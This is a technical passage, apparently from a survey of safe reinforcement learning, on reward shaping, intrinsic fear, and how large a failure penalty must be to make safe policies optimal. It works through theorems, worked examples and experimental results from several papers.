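When an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the shaped return, and the agent's actions affect which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Entering the better state earns 100 + 10γ and entering the worse one earns 1,000γ, so the shaped reward favours the worse state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

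Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends fixes this. That includes an ordinary state where a time limit ends the episode, though the state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but found that the imbalance can then reappear one step before the end. Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials in final states to speed up learning, even though this may change which policy is best.

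The leftover term matters for safety because a failure often ends the episode. In the machine example from the first section, γ = 0.9 and each fast step has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the machine. We can give the running machine a potential of 0 and the wrecked machine a potential of −100. If the wrecked machine stays in the simulation forever, breaking brings an immediate penalty of 0.9 × 100 = 90, and every later step adds 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10. Discounted back to the moment of breaking, these later rewards total 90 and cancel the penalty exactly. Running fast therefore still returns 10.53, and running slowly still returns 10.

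Now suppose the episode ends when the machine breaks and the designer leaves the final potential at −100. The agent never gets the 90 back, so the value of running fast falls to (2 − 0.1 × 90)/0.19, or about −37, and running slowly becomes the best policy. This makes the machine safe, but only because the designer broke the rule that guarantees shaping won't change the best policy. The shaping term now acts as an ordinary penalty of 90 for failure, and how large such a penalty has to be is a separate calculation.

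### A warning that experience can overrule

A potential can still give an early warning. Suppose the squares beside a cliff have a potential of −5, all others have 0, and there is no discounting. An agent that steps up to the edge loses 5 points immediately, so it can learn to be wary there before it has ever fallen. It regains those points if it steps back, but also if it falls, because the final state has a potential of zero. The warning therefore helps the agent learn sooner to avoid falling if that is a bad idea under the original reward, but the agent will eventually learn to take the risk if the original reward makes it worthwhile.

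Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values include the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess, which experience later corrects. The best guess would be the optimal value function, because the agent could then identify the best action in every state from the average immediate shaped reward alone. Designers rarely know that function, but an approximation can help. In a grid where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential, and the agent learned considerably faster.

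Even when shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a particular algorithm may not find it. *RECREG* (2026) applied potentials to a safety cost that its algorithms learn separately from the task reward. An automatically generated potential slightly destabilised one algorithm and made another, QL-λ, settle on the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A different design, which the paper calls cycle-based, improved both safety and task performance in QL-λ.

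### How an agent forgets a catastrophe

So far, the agent has remembered everything it learned. An agent can do this by keeping a table with a separate entry for every state, but such a table is impractical when there are millions of states. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q-values, and the network can forget what it learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes how this forgetting leads an agent to repeat catastrophes it had already learned to avoid.

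A DQN usually trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience. Early in training the agent fails often, so the buffer contains many failures and the network learns to assign low values to the actions that precede them. Once the agent stops failing, a buffer that holds 100,000 steps will contain only safe experience after another 100,000 steps. Each update still changes weights that the network also uses for states it no longer sees, so its estimates for dangerous states drift. Eventually a dangerous action may again have the highest estimated value, and the agent fails and relearns. Keeping all past experience only postpones the problem, because failures become an ever smaller share of the training examples.

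A larger penalty does not solve this. The network learns about the penalty from recorded failures, and once those records are gone, no new update reinforces it, however large it was. Even when the safe policy is optimal by a wide margin, the agent will still fail from time to time. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember that it should not.

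### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, stores dangerous experience separately and uses it to train a second network. The designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the agent copies the last k states before it into a *danger buffer*. The number k is the *fear radius*. Earlier states of the episode, and states from episodes without a catastrophe, go into a *safe buffer*.
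2. After every step, a classifier F trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. Its output F(s), between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the state *s* is to lead to catastrophe within k steps.
3. The DQN normally adjusts Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Intrinsic fear subtracts λF(s′) from this target, where λ is the *fear factor*. If the step ends the episode, the target is r − λ.
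4. The fear factor rises gradually from 0 to its full value, which Lipton and colleagues found made training more stable.

Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep all of them. Half of the classifier's training examples therefore still come from old failures, even if the DQN has gone a million steps without one, and the classifier's output continues to lower the value of actions that lead towards them.

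The labels depend on the agent's behavior when they were made. If a clumsy driver crashes five steps after entering a bend, the bend goes into the danger buffer, even if a better driver could have taken it safely. Later safe passages through the bend go into the safe buffer and lower the classifier's estimate of the danger, but the classifier never learns which states are irrecoverable in the sense defined in the first section.

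The fear term is not potential-based either. An agent that spends three steps in a state with F = 1 loses 3λ and gets nothing back when it leaves. With the potential Φ = −λF and no discounting, it would lose λ on entering and regain λ on leaving. Intrinsic fear can therefore change which policy is best, and the new policy may earn less task reward.

### How much return the fear can cost

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit for rewards between 0 and 1. They rescale the return to an average per step, weighted by the discount factor, so that it also lies between 0 and 1. Let J(π) be this average for a policy π under the original reward, and J_F(π) the average after subtracting the fear penalties. Let π* be the best policy under the original reward and π̃ the best policy with fear. If π* spends at most a share ε of its steps, weighted in the same way, in danger states, then

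J(π*) ≥ J(π̃) ≥ J_F(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λε.

Each step in a danger state lowers the return by at most λ, so J_F(π*) is at least J(π*) − λε. Since π̃ is the best policy with fear, J_F(π̃) is at least as high as J_F(π*). Removing the penalties cannot lower a return, so J(π̃) ≥ J_F(π̃). J(π*) is by definition the highest original return, so the fearful agent's original return is at most λε below the maximum.

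If λ = 0.5 and the optimal policy is in danger one per cent of the time, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. If the optimal policy never enters a danger state, the fearful agent loses nothing. The effect then resembles that of potential-based shaping, because the safe policy was already the best one and the fear only helps the agent find it sooner and avoid forgetting it.

In many tasks, however, ε is large. Lipton and colleagues mention a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, so that the best shave is just short of an injury, and a vehicle that gets more reward for driving faster. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short route with an average reward of 0.8, half of it along the edge of a loading dock, or a safe detour with an average reward of 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the short route is worth 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 after the fear penalty, so the robot takes the detour and gives up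 0.2, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.25. With λ = 0.2, the short route is still worth 0.7, so the robot keeps driving along the edge.

In the second case the robot loses no return, and its risk of falling doesn't change. The theorem limits the reward an agent gives up, but not the number of catastrophes, and the limit is tightest when λ is small and the fear has least influence. With λ = 40 the formula allows a loss of 20, which is uninformative because the average reward cannot exceed 1. The actual loss is still 0.2, because the detour remains available. By the same reasoning as in the proof, the fearful agent always earns at least as much as the best policy that avoids danger states. Neither λ nor ε measures how often robots fall off the dock, which determines whether giving up 0.2 is a waste or what the designer wanted.

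All this assumes a perfect classifier. A second theorem shows that the loss from classification errors shrinks towards zero as the number N of training examples grows. The proof limits the error rate to 3,200 × (VC + log(1/δ))/N, where VC measures how complex a pattern the classifier can fit and δ is the chance that the limit does not hold. Even for a VC of 1,000, which is modest for a neural network, this limit falls below 100 per cent only when N exceeds 3.2 million. The theorem therefore describes learning with unlimited data and gives little assurance about an actual training run. The examples also have to come from the states that the final policy visits, which change during learning.

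### Results on the hill, the cart and three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues built a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to provoke forgetting. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward is the player's position, so it is highest at the right-hand edge, but passing either edge makes the player fall and ends the episode. The best policy is to move right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN soon learned a good policy, but with further training it began to move right every turn. A player who does this from the middle of the hill falls off after about 50 turns.

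With a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. The theorem guarantees very little here, because with λ = 40 its guarantee is meaningful only if the best policy is in danger less than 2.5 per cent of the time, and reward on this hill rises right up to the edge. But the agent could instead stay a tenth of the hill further down and lose only 0.1 reward per turn.

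In Cart-Pole, a standard test, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It gets 1 point per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. The ordinary DQN kept failing at a constant rate, and a conflict between reward and safety cannot explain this because the two coincide here.

Intrinsic fear at first worked unreliably in Cart-Pole. With a radius of 5, some runs survived for millions of steps and others failed many times. In the bad runs, the classifier gave a non-zero danger estimate for exactly the five moves before a failure, when it was already too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave estimates between 0.1 and 0.5, which let the agent distinguish mild danger from certain danger. Lipton and colleagues therefore chose a radius of 20, and the agents trained with intrinsic fear then far outperformed the plain DQN. The radius has to reach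 back beyond the point where failure becomes unavoidable. The car in the first section needs four seconds to stop from 20 metres per second. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a radius of 5 would mark only the last half second before the crash.

They also tried three Atari games, with a radius of 5, a fear factor of 0.5 and every lost life counted as a catastrophe:

- In Freeway, a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road. The plain DQN scored nothing in several thousand episodes, while the agent with fear learned quickly. Being hit by a car produced a learning signal long before the first successful crossing did.
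- In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not collide with them, the agent with fear scored more and died less often.
- In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, it scored more but died about as often as the plain DQN.

For Seaquest, Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have reached policies that accept deaths in exchange for a higher score. The size of the penalty makes this plausible. If the classifier marks only the five steps before a death, the fear penalties add up to about 3 units of reward, including 0.5 for the death itself. An agent that can gain more than that by taking a risk still has a reason to take it, even though intrinsic fear keeps it from forgetting the danger.

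### Is it enough to remember failures more often?

Lipton and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting more simply, by training the DQN on old catastrophes more often, but found no improvement over the ordinary DQN. They infer that the agent needs the wider danger zone as well as the memory.

More recent work suggests the outcome also depends on what the agent learns from stored failures. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) split the reward into positive and negative parts and train a separate value function on each, with each part's policy influencing the other's learning. In a simulated three-room maze, they compared no replay buffer, one shared buffer, and separate buffers for reward-related and punishment-related experience. When the two parts influenced each other strongly, agents with no buffer or a shared one often reverted to risky shortcuts.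 Separate buffers preserved enough experience of collisions to prevent this.

The two results are compatible. Lipton and colleagues changed how often a single value estimate was trained on catastrophes, whereas Wang and Uchibe gave punishment its own value estimate so that the far more frequent ordinary experience could not overwrite it as easily. Their agents still have to collide with things to learn, and Wang and Uchibe distinguish this approach from constrained methods, which aim to prevent the failures.

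### Fear without dying first

Intrinsic fear also needs real catastrophes to fill its danger buffer. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent to fear a danger it had not experienced, much as a child learns from a parent's warning. They used Sidewalk, a task in the 3D simulator Miniworld. In this task, the agent sees only part of its surroundings, and entering a dangerous area ends the episode without a penalty.

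The researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the danger in three steps and 38 in which it moved in other directions. They trained a neural network with an external memory to tell the two apart. As the agent learned, the network compared its last three images with these examples to estimate the probability of a dangerous approach. If the estimate was above a threshold, a penalty proportional to it was subtracted from the agent's reward. The agent learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps, and the results are averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes.

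| Method | Average episode length | Average fear penalty per episode | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | 29.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 6.2 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 3.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 9.5 | 0.001 |

Fear of sequences lengthened episodes by 12 per cent at the low threshold and 18 per cent at the middle one, so the agents stayed out of danger for longer. At the high threshold they survived for less time than without fear. They did not learn the task at any of these thresholds. An earlier method that starts from a known good policy reaches an average reward of 0.769, which Sanchez and colleagues treat as an upper limit. They attribute part of the gap to PPO's weak exploration. An agent can also achieve long episodes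 by avoiding everything, including the goal, so long episodes are only a limited success.

The agent whose fear signal was based on single images did worse than the one without fear, for the same reason seen in the example of the robot at the pit. Its network detected some danger in almost every image, so the agent lost about half a point per step wherever it went, until it entered the dangerous area. A fear signal that never falls to zero can drive an agent into the state it is supposed to avoid.

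### Danger signals that adjust themselves

Later systems no longer keep the weight of the fear fixed. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, present SAGE, which trains several neural networks to predict what will happen next on the road. Its fear signal is

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂,

where ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ̂ is the networks' uncertainty and β, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. The uncertainty term allows the signal to rise in an unfamiliar situation even if the car has never crashed in a similar one. When the researchers moved the car to a new route after 1,000 episodes, the average fear rose at once and then declined as the car adapted.

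SAGE subtracts λF from the value of an action, much like intrinsic fear, but adjusts λ during training. The designer sets a limit on average fear instead of choosing λ, which rises when average fear is above the limit and falls when it is below. When fear exceeds a second threshold, which is lower in unfamiliar situations, an expert policy takes over the driving and the agent learns from its corrections.

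Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on traffic scenarios recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, some altered so that other cars drove more dangerously. In 100 altered scenarios that the agents had not trained on, SAGE collided in 13.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 43.8 per cent for SAC, a standard algorithm without a danger signal, and 29.0 per cent for FNI-RL, an earlier method with a learned fear signal but without SAGE's expert takeovers. SAGE drove only about 5 per cent more slowly than SAC.

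These figures do not isolate the effect of fear, because SAGE also had an expert to learn from. The comparison with SAC also favors any method with a separate safety signal. A collision subtracts 1 from the task reward, the same amount that one unit of forward progress adds, so an algorithm trained only on this reward gains little by avoiding crashes. The gap between SAC and FNI-RL is better evidence that a learned danger signal helps, though those two methods also differ in other ways.

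The classical guarantee also doesn't apply to a signal that changes during training, because it covers only a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of adaptive reward methods and finds that it is still unknown how fast such a signal can change without destabilising the learner. Hu and colleagues warn of a more immediate problem in their own system, where the fear estimate may be wrong if sensors are damaged or traffic is highly unusual, and the expert may then take over too late.

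## How large must a penalty be to make the safe policy the best one?

A penalty is large enough when every policy that risks failure has a lower return than the best policy that avoids it. The size needed depends on how much reward the agent can collect before failing, how long failure takes, how heavily the agent discounts future rewards, and how likely failure is. The calculation is simplest in a deterministic environment, because a wrong action then always leads to failure.

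### A bound for worlds without chance

Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty that is large enough in any such world. They treat failure as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it loses C at every step. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An action is unsafe if it makes failure unavoidable, and the failure then follows within H steps.

At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action earns r_max on each of H steps and loses C on every step after that. With discounting, this adds up to

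[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).

An agent that takes a safe action can stay out of failure forever. Even if it earns only r_min at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action therefore has the higher return whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The table gives the result for rewards between 0 and 1. Losing C at every step forever is equivalent to losing C/(1 − γ) once, and the last column gives this one-time penalty.

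| Discount factor γ | Steps to failure H | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,023 | 2,046 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 0.495 | 49.5 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 66.7 | 667 |

The car in the first section needs 40 steps to stop from 20 metres per second. With γ = 0.99, a modest penalty is enough to make the safe policy the best one, but with γ = 0.9 the penalty must be more than ten times as large.

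The formula also accounts for the constant shifts in reward that made the robot jump into the pit. If every reward falls by 1, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, the required C for γ = 0.99 and H = 10 rises by 1 to 1.106, which keeps failure worse than an ordinary step by the same amount as before.

Most tasks need a smaller penalty than the formula gives, because it assumes that the agent heading for failure earns the highest reward until it fails and the careful agent earns the lowest reward forever. A designer also has to guess H, which depends on how the system moves. Thomas and colleagues used H = 10 and γ = 0.99 for all their simulated robots, after finding that H = 5 worked slightly worse. Their agent looks H steps ahead with a learned model of its environment, and the model's errors build up with every predicted step, which is a reason not to choose a much larger H even though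 it would be safer in theory.

Thomas and colleagues' guarantee holds even with an imperfect model, provided that the model returns a set of possible next states that always includes the true one and the agent judges each action by the worst state in that set. If some action still has an estimated return of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest estimate is safe, because every unsafe action has an estimate below that threshold. The proof does not cover the robots they trained in their experiments, where they averaged over several models instead. They did this because judging by the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

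Offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded data, can use the same comparison. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses it to cap the estimated return of unsafe actions, and applies the same cap to actions missing from the data.

### A finite threshold, and what moves it

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result for a penalty p that the agent incurs once, when it fails. There is a finite threshold p* above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state. These policies also achieve the highest return possible without failing, so the penalty and the strict constraint lead to the same behaviour. A penalty of ten times p* works as well as one just above p*, because the optimal policies never incur it from a viable state.

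For a system that moves in discrete steps, they give the value

p* = [R_U(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_low]/γᵀ.

T is the longest time the system can take to fail after leaving the viability kernel, and R_U is the highest reward available outside the kernel. R_out is the highest reward for an action that leaves the kernel or takes place outside it, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside. V_low is the lowest value of any viable state under the constraint. Like the bound of Thomas and colleagues, this penalty is sufficient, but a smaller one may also work.

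The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic, rewards are bounded, T is finite and the agent finds an exactly optimal policy. It also holds for systems that keep running and earning reward after a failure, but with a higher threshold. T can be infinite in models whose motion changes smoothly with the state, because a system that has only just left the kernel may take arbitrarily long to fail. Massiani and colleagues regard this as a flaw of such models, since the real systems fail within a limited time. The assumption of exact optimality is harder to defend. In a neural network, lowering the value of a dangerous state also changes the values of nearby safe states, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is then enough.

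Dividing by γᵀ makes the threshold grow exponentially with the time to failure, T. The discount factor γ sets a *horizon* τ, the time after which a reward has about 37 per cent of its full weight. The horizon is about 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1.4 steps for γ = 0.5. The threshold grows roughly as e^(T/τ), so the penalty must be very large when the time to failure is much longer than the horizon.

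One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time while it is on the shelf, earns 1 per unit of time while it is falling, and neither gains nor loses at the far end, where it is safe. From the ledge, the walk to the far end takes five units of time. The threshold, calculated from their formula for this example, is:

| Horizon τ | Duration of the fall | Penalty must exceed |
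|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 59.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 294.8 |

Lengthening the horizon from 0.2 to 1 lowers the threshold sharply, because the agent gives more weight to the crash at the end of the fall. Lengthening it further raises the threshold, because the agent also gives more weight to the unpleasant walk. Without discounting, the penalty has to exceed 6, which is 5 to offset the unpleasantness of the walk plus 1 to offset the pleasure of the fall.

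A fall of five units is no worse for the robot than a fall of one, yet it requires a penalty 67 times as large. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. For the car, that would mean applying the penalty when the braking distance first exceeds the distance to the pedestrian, instead of at the collision. The designer would need to know the braking distance to do this. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) also objects to fixed penalties, because discounting shrinks them until safe and irrecoverable states have similar values. Its method learns safety from a separate reward designed to keep those values apart.

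The task reward matters as much as the horizon. Massiani and colleagues calculated thresholds for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. They gave it the task of settling at a particular distance from the planet and tried several rewards:

- With a reward of 1 for resting exactly at the target and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. The satellite can reach the target from every viable state, and it earns nothing on the way to a failure.
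- With a reward of 1 for being near the target distance at any speed, the penalty has to be 111. A satellite that passes through this zone too fast to avoid failing still collects the reward.
- With a loss of 1 for moving fast and a further loss for using the thruster, the penalty has to be 136, because some viable states can only be kept safe by paying these costs.

Engineers add rewards like the second and third to make learning easier. Rewards inside the viability kernel and losses outside it never raise the threshold, but losses inside and rewards outside can raise it a lot. So a designer who changes one of these terms has to check again that the penalty is large enough.

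### When an unsafe action only risks failure

The machine from the first section involves chance, because each fast step wrecks it only with probability *q*. Suppose the agent loses p once, on arriving in the wrecked state. With γ = 0.9, the value V of running fast satisfies

V = 2 + 0.9[(1 − q)V − qp].

Running slowly is worth 10. Putting V = 10 into the equation and solving for p gives the penalty at which the two speeds are equal, so slow running is best when

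p > 1/(0.9q) − 10, or about 1.11/q − 10.

The penalty has to exceed about 1.1 for q = 0.1, 101 for q = 0.01, and 1,101 for q = 0.001. When q is above the break-even point of one in nine from the first section, no penalty is needed.

With any fixed penalty, the agent therefore still accepts some risks. With p = 1,000, it runs the machine fast whenever q is below about 0.0011. At q = 0.001, fast running has a value of 10.9, against 10 for slow running, and wrecks the machine after 1,000 steps on average. A designer who knows q can easily calculate a sufficient penalty. But rare failures are the hardest to measure, and a designer who believes that q is 0.01 when it is 0.001 will choose a penalty about eleven times too small.

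The difficulty is worse if the agent can choose how much risk to take. Suppose the machine has a dial instead of two speeds. Setting the dial to x raises the reward per step from 1 to 1 + x and wrecks the machine with probability x² per step. Near zero, the extra reward is much larger than the extra risk. For example, a setting of 0.001 adds a thousandth of a unit of reward per step, at a risk of one in a million. The best setting is about 1/(1.8p + 18), which shrinks as the penalty p grows but never reaches zero. With p = 1,000, the agent sets the dial to about 0.00055 and wrecks the machine about once every 3.3 million steps. A strict constraint would set the dial to exactly zero.

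Some designers would accept a risk of one failure in 3.3 million steps, but a penalty controls the level of risk only indirectly. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to systems with random disturbances, as long as the agent can avoid failure under every possible disturbance. Where every policy carries some risk, they expect penalties to make the resulting policy worse.

### One penalty for every task

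These thresholds all depend on the task reward, so a new task may need a new penalty. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that works for any task in a given environment. They do not discount rewards, and their episodes end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. Since chance may make some failures unavoidable, they call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

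Their formula depends on two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the highest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. The *controllability*, written K here, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, the difference in that chance is measured from the state where it is largest, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. Read literally, this makes K zero whenever two policies are equally safe from every state, so the definition makes sense only for pairs that differ in safety.

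The *Minmax penalty* is the reward that the agent should receive for entering an unsafe state:

R = min{r_min, (r_min − r_max) · D/K}.

This formula comes from a worst-case argument. If 0 lies between the lowest and highest rewards, the returns of two policies can differ by at most (r_max − r_min)D before the episode ends. The riskier policy's probability of ending in an unsafe state is higher by at least K. A penalty greater than (r_max − r_min)D/K for ending in an unsafe state therefore outweighs anything the riskier policy could have gained before then.

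Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a chain-walk that has four states and a reward of −1 per move. When moves are deterministic, one action leads directly to the unsafe state and the other leads to the goal in two moves, for a return of −2. If the unsafe state also has a reward of −1, the agent goes there to save a move. It takes the longer route to the goal once the unsafe state's reward falls below −2, which is the value the formula gives for D = 2 and K = 1. If moves go wrong with probability 0.4, K falls to 0.2, which makes the penalty five times as large for the same diameter. At 0.5, the agent's choices have no effect on its safety, so no penalty can make it safer.

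The accompanying theorem states that, whatever the task, any reward below R in the unsafe states makes every optimal policy safe, and any reward above R makes the optimal policy unsafe. A small example contradicts the second claim. Suppose an agent chooses between two exits, a safe one with a reward of 1 and an unsafe one, and every other reward is 0. Then r_min = 0, r_max = 1, D = 1 and K = 1, so the formula gives R = −1. But the optimal policy is also safe if the unsafe exit has a reward of −0.5 or even 0, since both are less than 1.

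The formula can give a much larger penalty than a particular task needs. For instance, the robot from the pit example might start in a corridor, with the pit one step away at one end and the goal 30 steps away at the other. Its rewards range from −1 for an ordinary step to 9 for the step that reaches the goal. With D = 30 and K = 1, the formula gives a pit reward of −300. Walking to the goal returns −20, as before, so any pit reward below −20 is enough. The formula's penalty is larger because it must also work for every other task with the same range of rewards, including one with rewards of 9 along the way to the pit.

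*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, drops the claim. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that gives safe optimal policies regardless of the task rewards, and uses diameter and controllability only to bound it from below and above. It also proves that calculating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

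Their learning algorithm avoids the calculation. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far, and whenever it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest minus the highest. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule and stresses that it works with any standard algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

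The 2023 paper tested the rule in a small grid with a lava square, a wall and a goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. Among fixed lava rewards between −5 and 0, those close to 0 led to policies that often ended in the lava, while those close to −5 made the agent learn more slowly. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When half the actions were random, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it still fell into the lava more often than before because it started right beside the lava.

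However, the rule doesn't limit how large the penalty can grow. In an irrecoverable state where the next step is certain to fail, the estimated value approaches the penalty itself. The lowest value minus the highest is then more negative than the current penalty, so the next penalty is larger, and this can repeat for as long as the agent keeps visiting such states. Under the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, an ever larger penalty would do no harm in a deterministic world if the agent could find the optimal policy exactly, but an excessive penalty does harm agents that have to learn the policy.

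### What an oversized penalty costs

A large penalty for a rare failure makes the agent's rewards noisy. For the machine with q = 0.001, a penalty of 1,101 is just enough to make slow running best. Of every 1,000 fast steps, about 999 incur no penalty and one incurs the full 1,101. The average penalty is 1.1 per step, slightly more than the extra reward of 1, but the standard deviation is about 35. An agent needs roughly 120,000 fast steps to estimate the average to within 0.1. With q = 0.01 and a penalty of 101, it needs about 10,000.

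In general, the variance is close to q · p². If the designer raises p in proportion to 1/q to cover rarer failures, the variance also grows in proportion to 1/q. A penalty twice as large as needed quadruples the variance. Many algorithms use sampled returns to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy to improve it, and noisier returns make this estimate noisier. Most batches of experience contain no failure and push the policy toward running faster, while the occasional batch with a failure pushes it abruptly the other way.

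Early failures can also make an agent overly cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) studied this in four layouts of the island environment described earlier, where a robot has to reach a goal without touching the water. The agent, a deep Q-network, took an image of the grid as input. It received a reward only at the goal and a penalty for entering the water, which ended the episode.

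The network soon assigned low values to nearly all states, including those far from the water. The agent stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended at the 100-step limit. It stayed safe but did not reach the goal consistently. When another agent also received its distance from the nearest water as an input, it learned which squares were risky, kept exploring and found the best route.

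This experiment shows that a penalty can spread to harmless states when the network cannot distinguish them from dangerous ones. Mani and colleagues link this to *primacy bias*, the tendency of early experience to have a lasting influence on what a network learns. A larger penalty gives those early experiences more weight. Both agents faced the same penalty, though, so the experiment does not show how timidity varies with the size of the penalty.

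Direct comparisons of penalty sizes are less common. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for constraint violations with an ordinary learning agent and got the highest return with 0.1. Raising the penalty to 1 reduced performance somewhat, but the returns alone don't show which penalty was safest.

Researchers still tend to pick penalties by hand and work around the side effects. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with agents that lose a reward of either 1 or 1,000 for every step that takes them out of the safe set. In the test on a simulated four-rotor drone, the penalised agent started from a policy that could already follow a flight path, because an untrained agent would have explored poorly. Knox and colleagues recommended the same remedy for cars that learn to stay parked.

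Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. In their theory, a penalty that is too small fails completely and one that is too large does no harm, but a designer training a neural network has reason to avoid both. The formulas above give the smallest sufficient penalty only in special cases like the shelf.

### Agents that keep some randomness

All of these thresholds assume an agent that always takes the action with the highest value. Several widely used algorithms, including SAC, instead train an agent to act partly at random. They add a bonus to the reward for the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices over the available actions. This *entropy regularisation* encourages exploration. The temperature, α, sets the size of the bonus.

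*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the objective includes an entropy bonus, no finite penalty is exactly equivalent to a constraint. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value, including future entropy bonuses, and α is the weight on the entropy bonus. A finite penalty can make Q very low for an unsafe action, but the probability of choosing that action never reaches zero.

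Suppose an agent has one safe and one unsafe action, and the value of the safe one is higher by Δ. It takes the unsafe action with probability 1/(1 + e^(Δ/α)). For Δ = 10 and α = 1, this is about 0.0045 per cent, so an agent that faces the choice 10,000 times has a 36 per cent chance of taking the unsafe action at least once. If α doubles to 2, the probability per choice rises to 0.67 per cent, and the chance of at least one unsafe action reaches 49 per cent after only 100 choices. Returning to the original risk would then require doubling Δ to 20.

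The theorem in the 2025 paper covers deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions. For any probability δ above zero, some finite penalty brings the probability of each unsafe action below δ in every viable state. A finite penalty can also bring the policy as close as desired to the one that is optimal under the constraint. The penalty has to grow with the temperature. In the paper's grid world, where the agent walks past a cliff, every fixed penalty eventually became too small as the temperature rose.

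If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in every viable state is safe, so a trained agent can still avoid failure entirely by always taking its most probable action. Designers often deploy agents this way, but during training the agent samples its actions at random. Thomas and colleagues' bound on C assumes that the agent always takes the highest-value action, so it applies only approximately to their algorithm, which is built on SAC.

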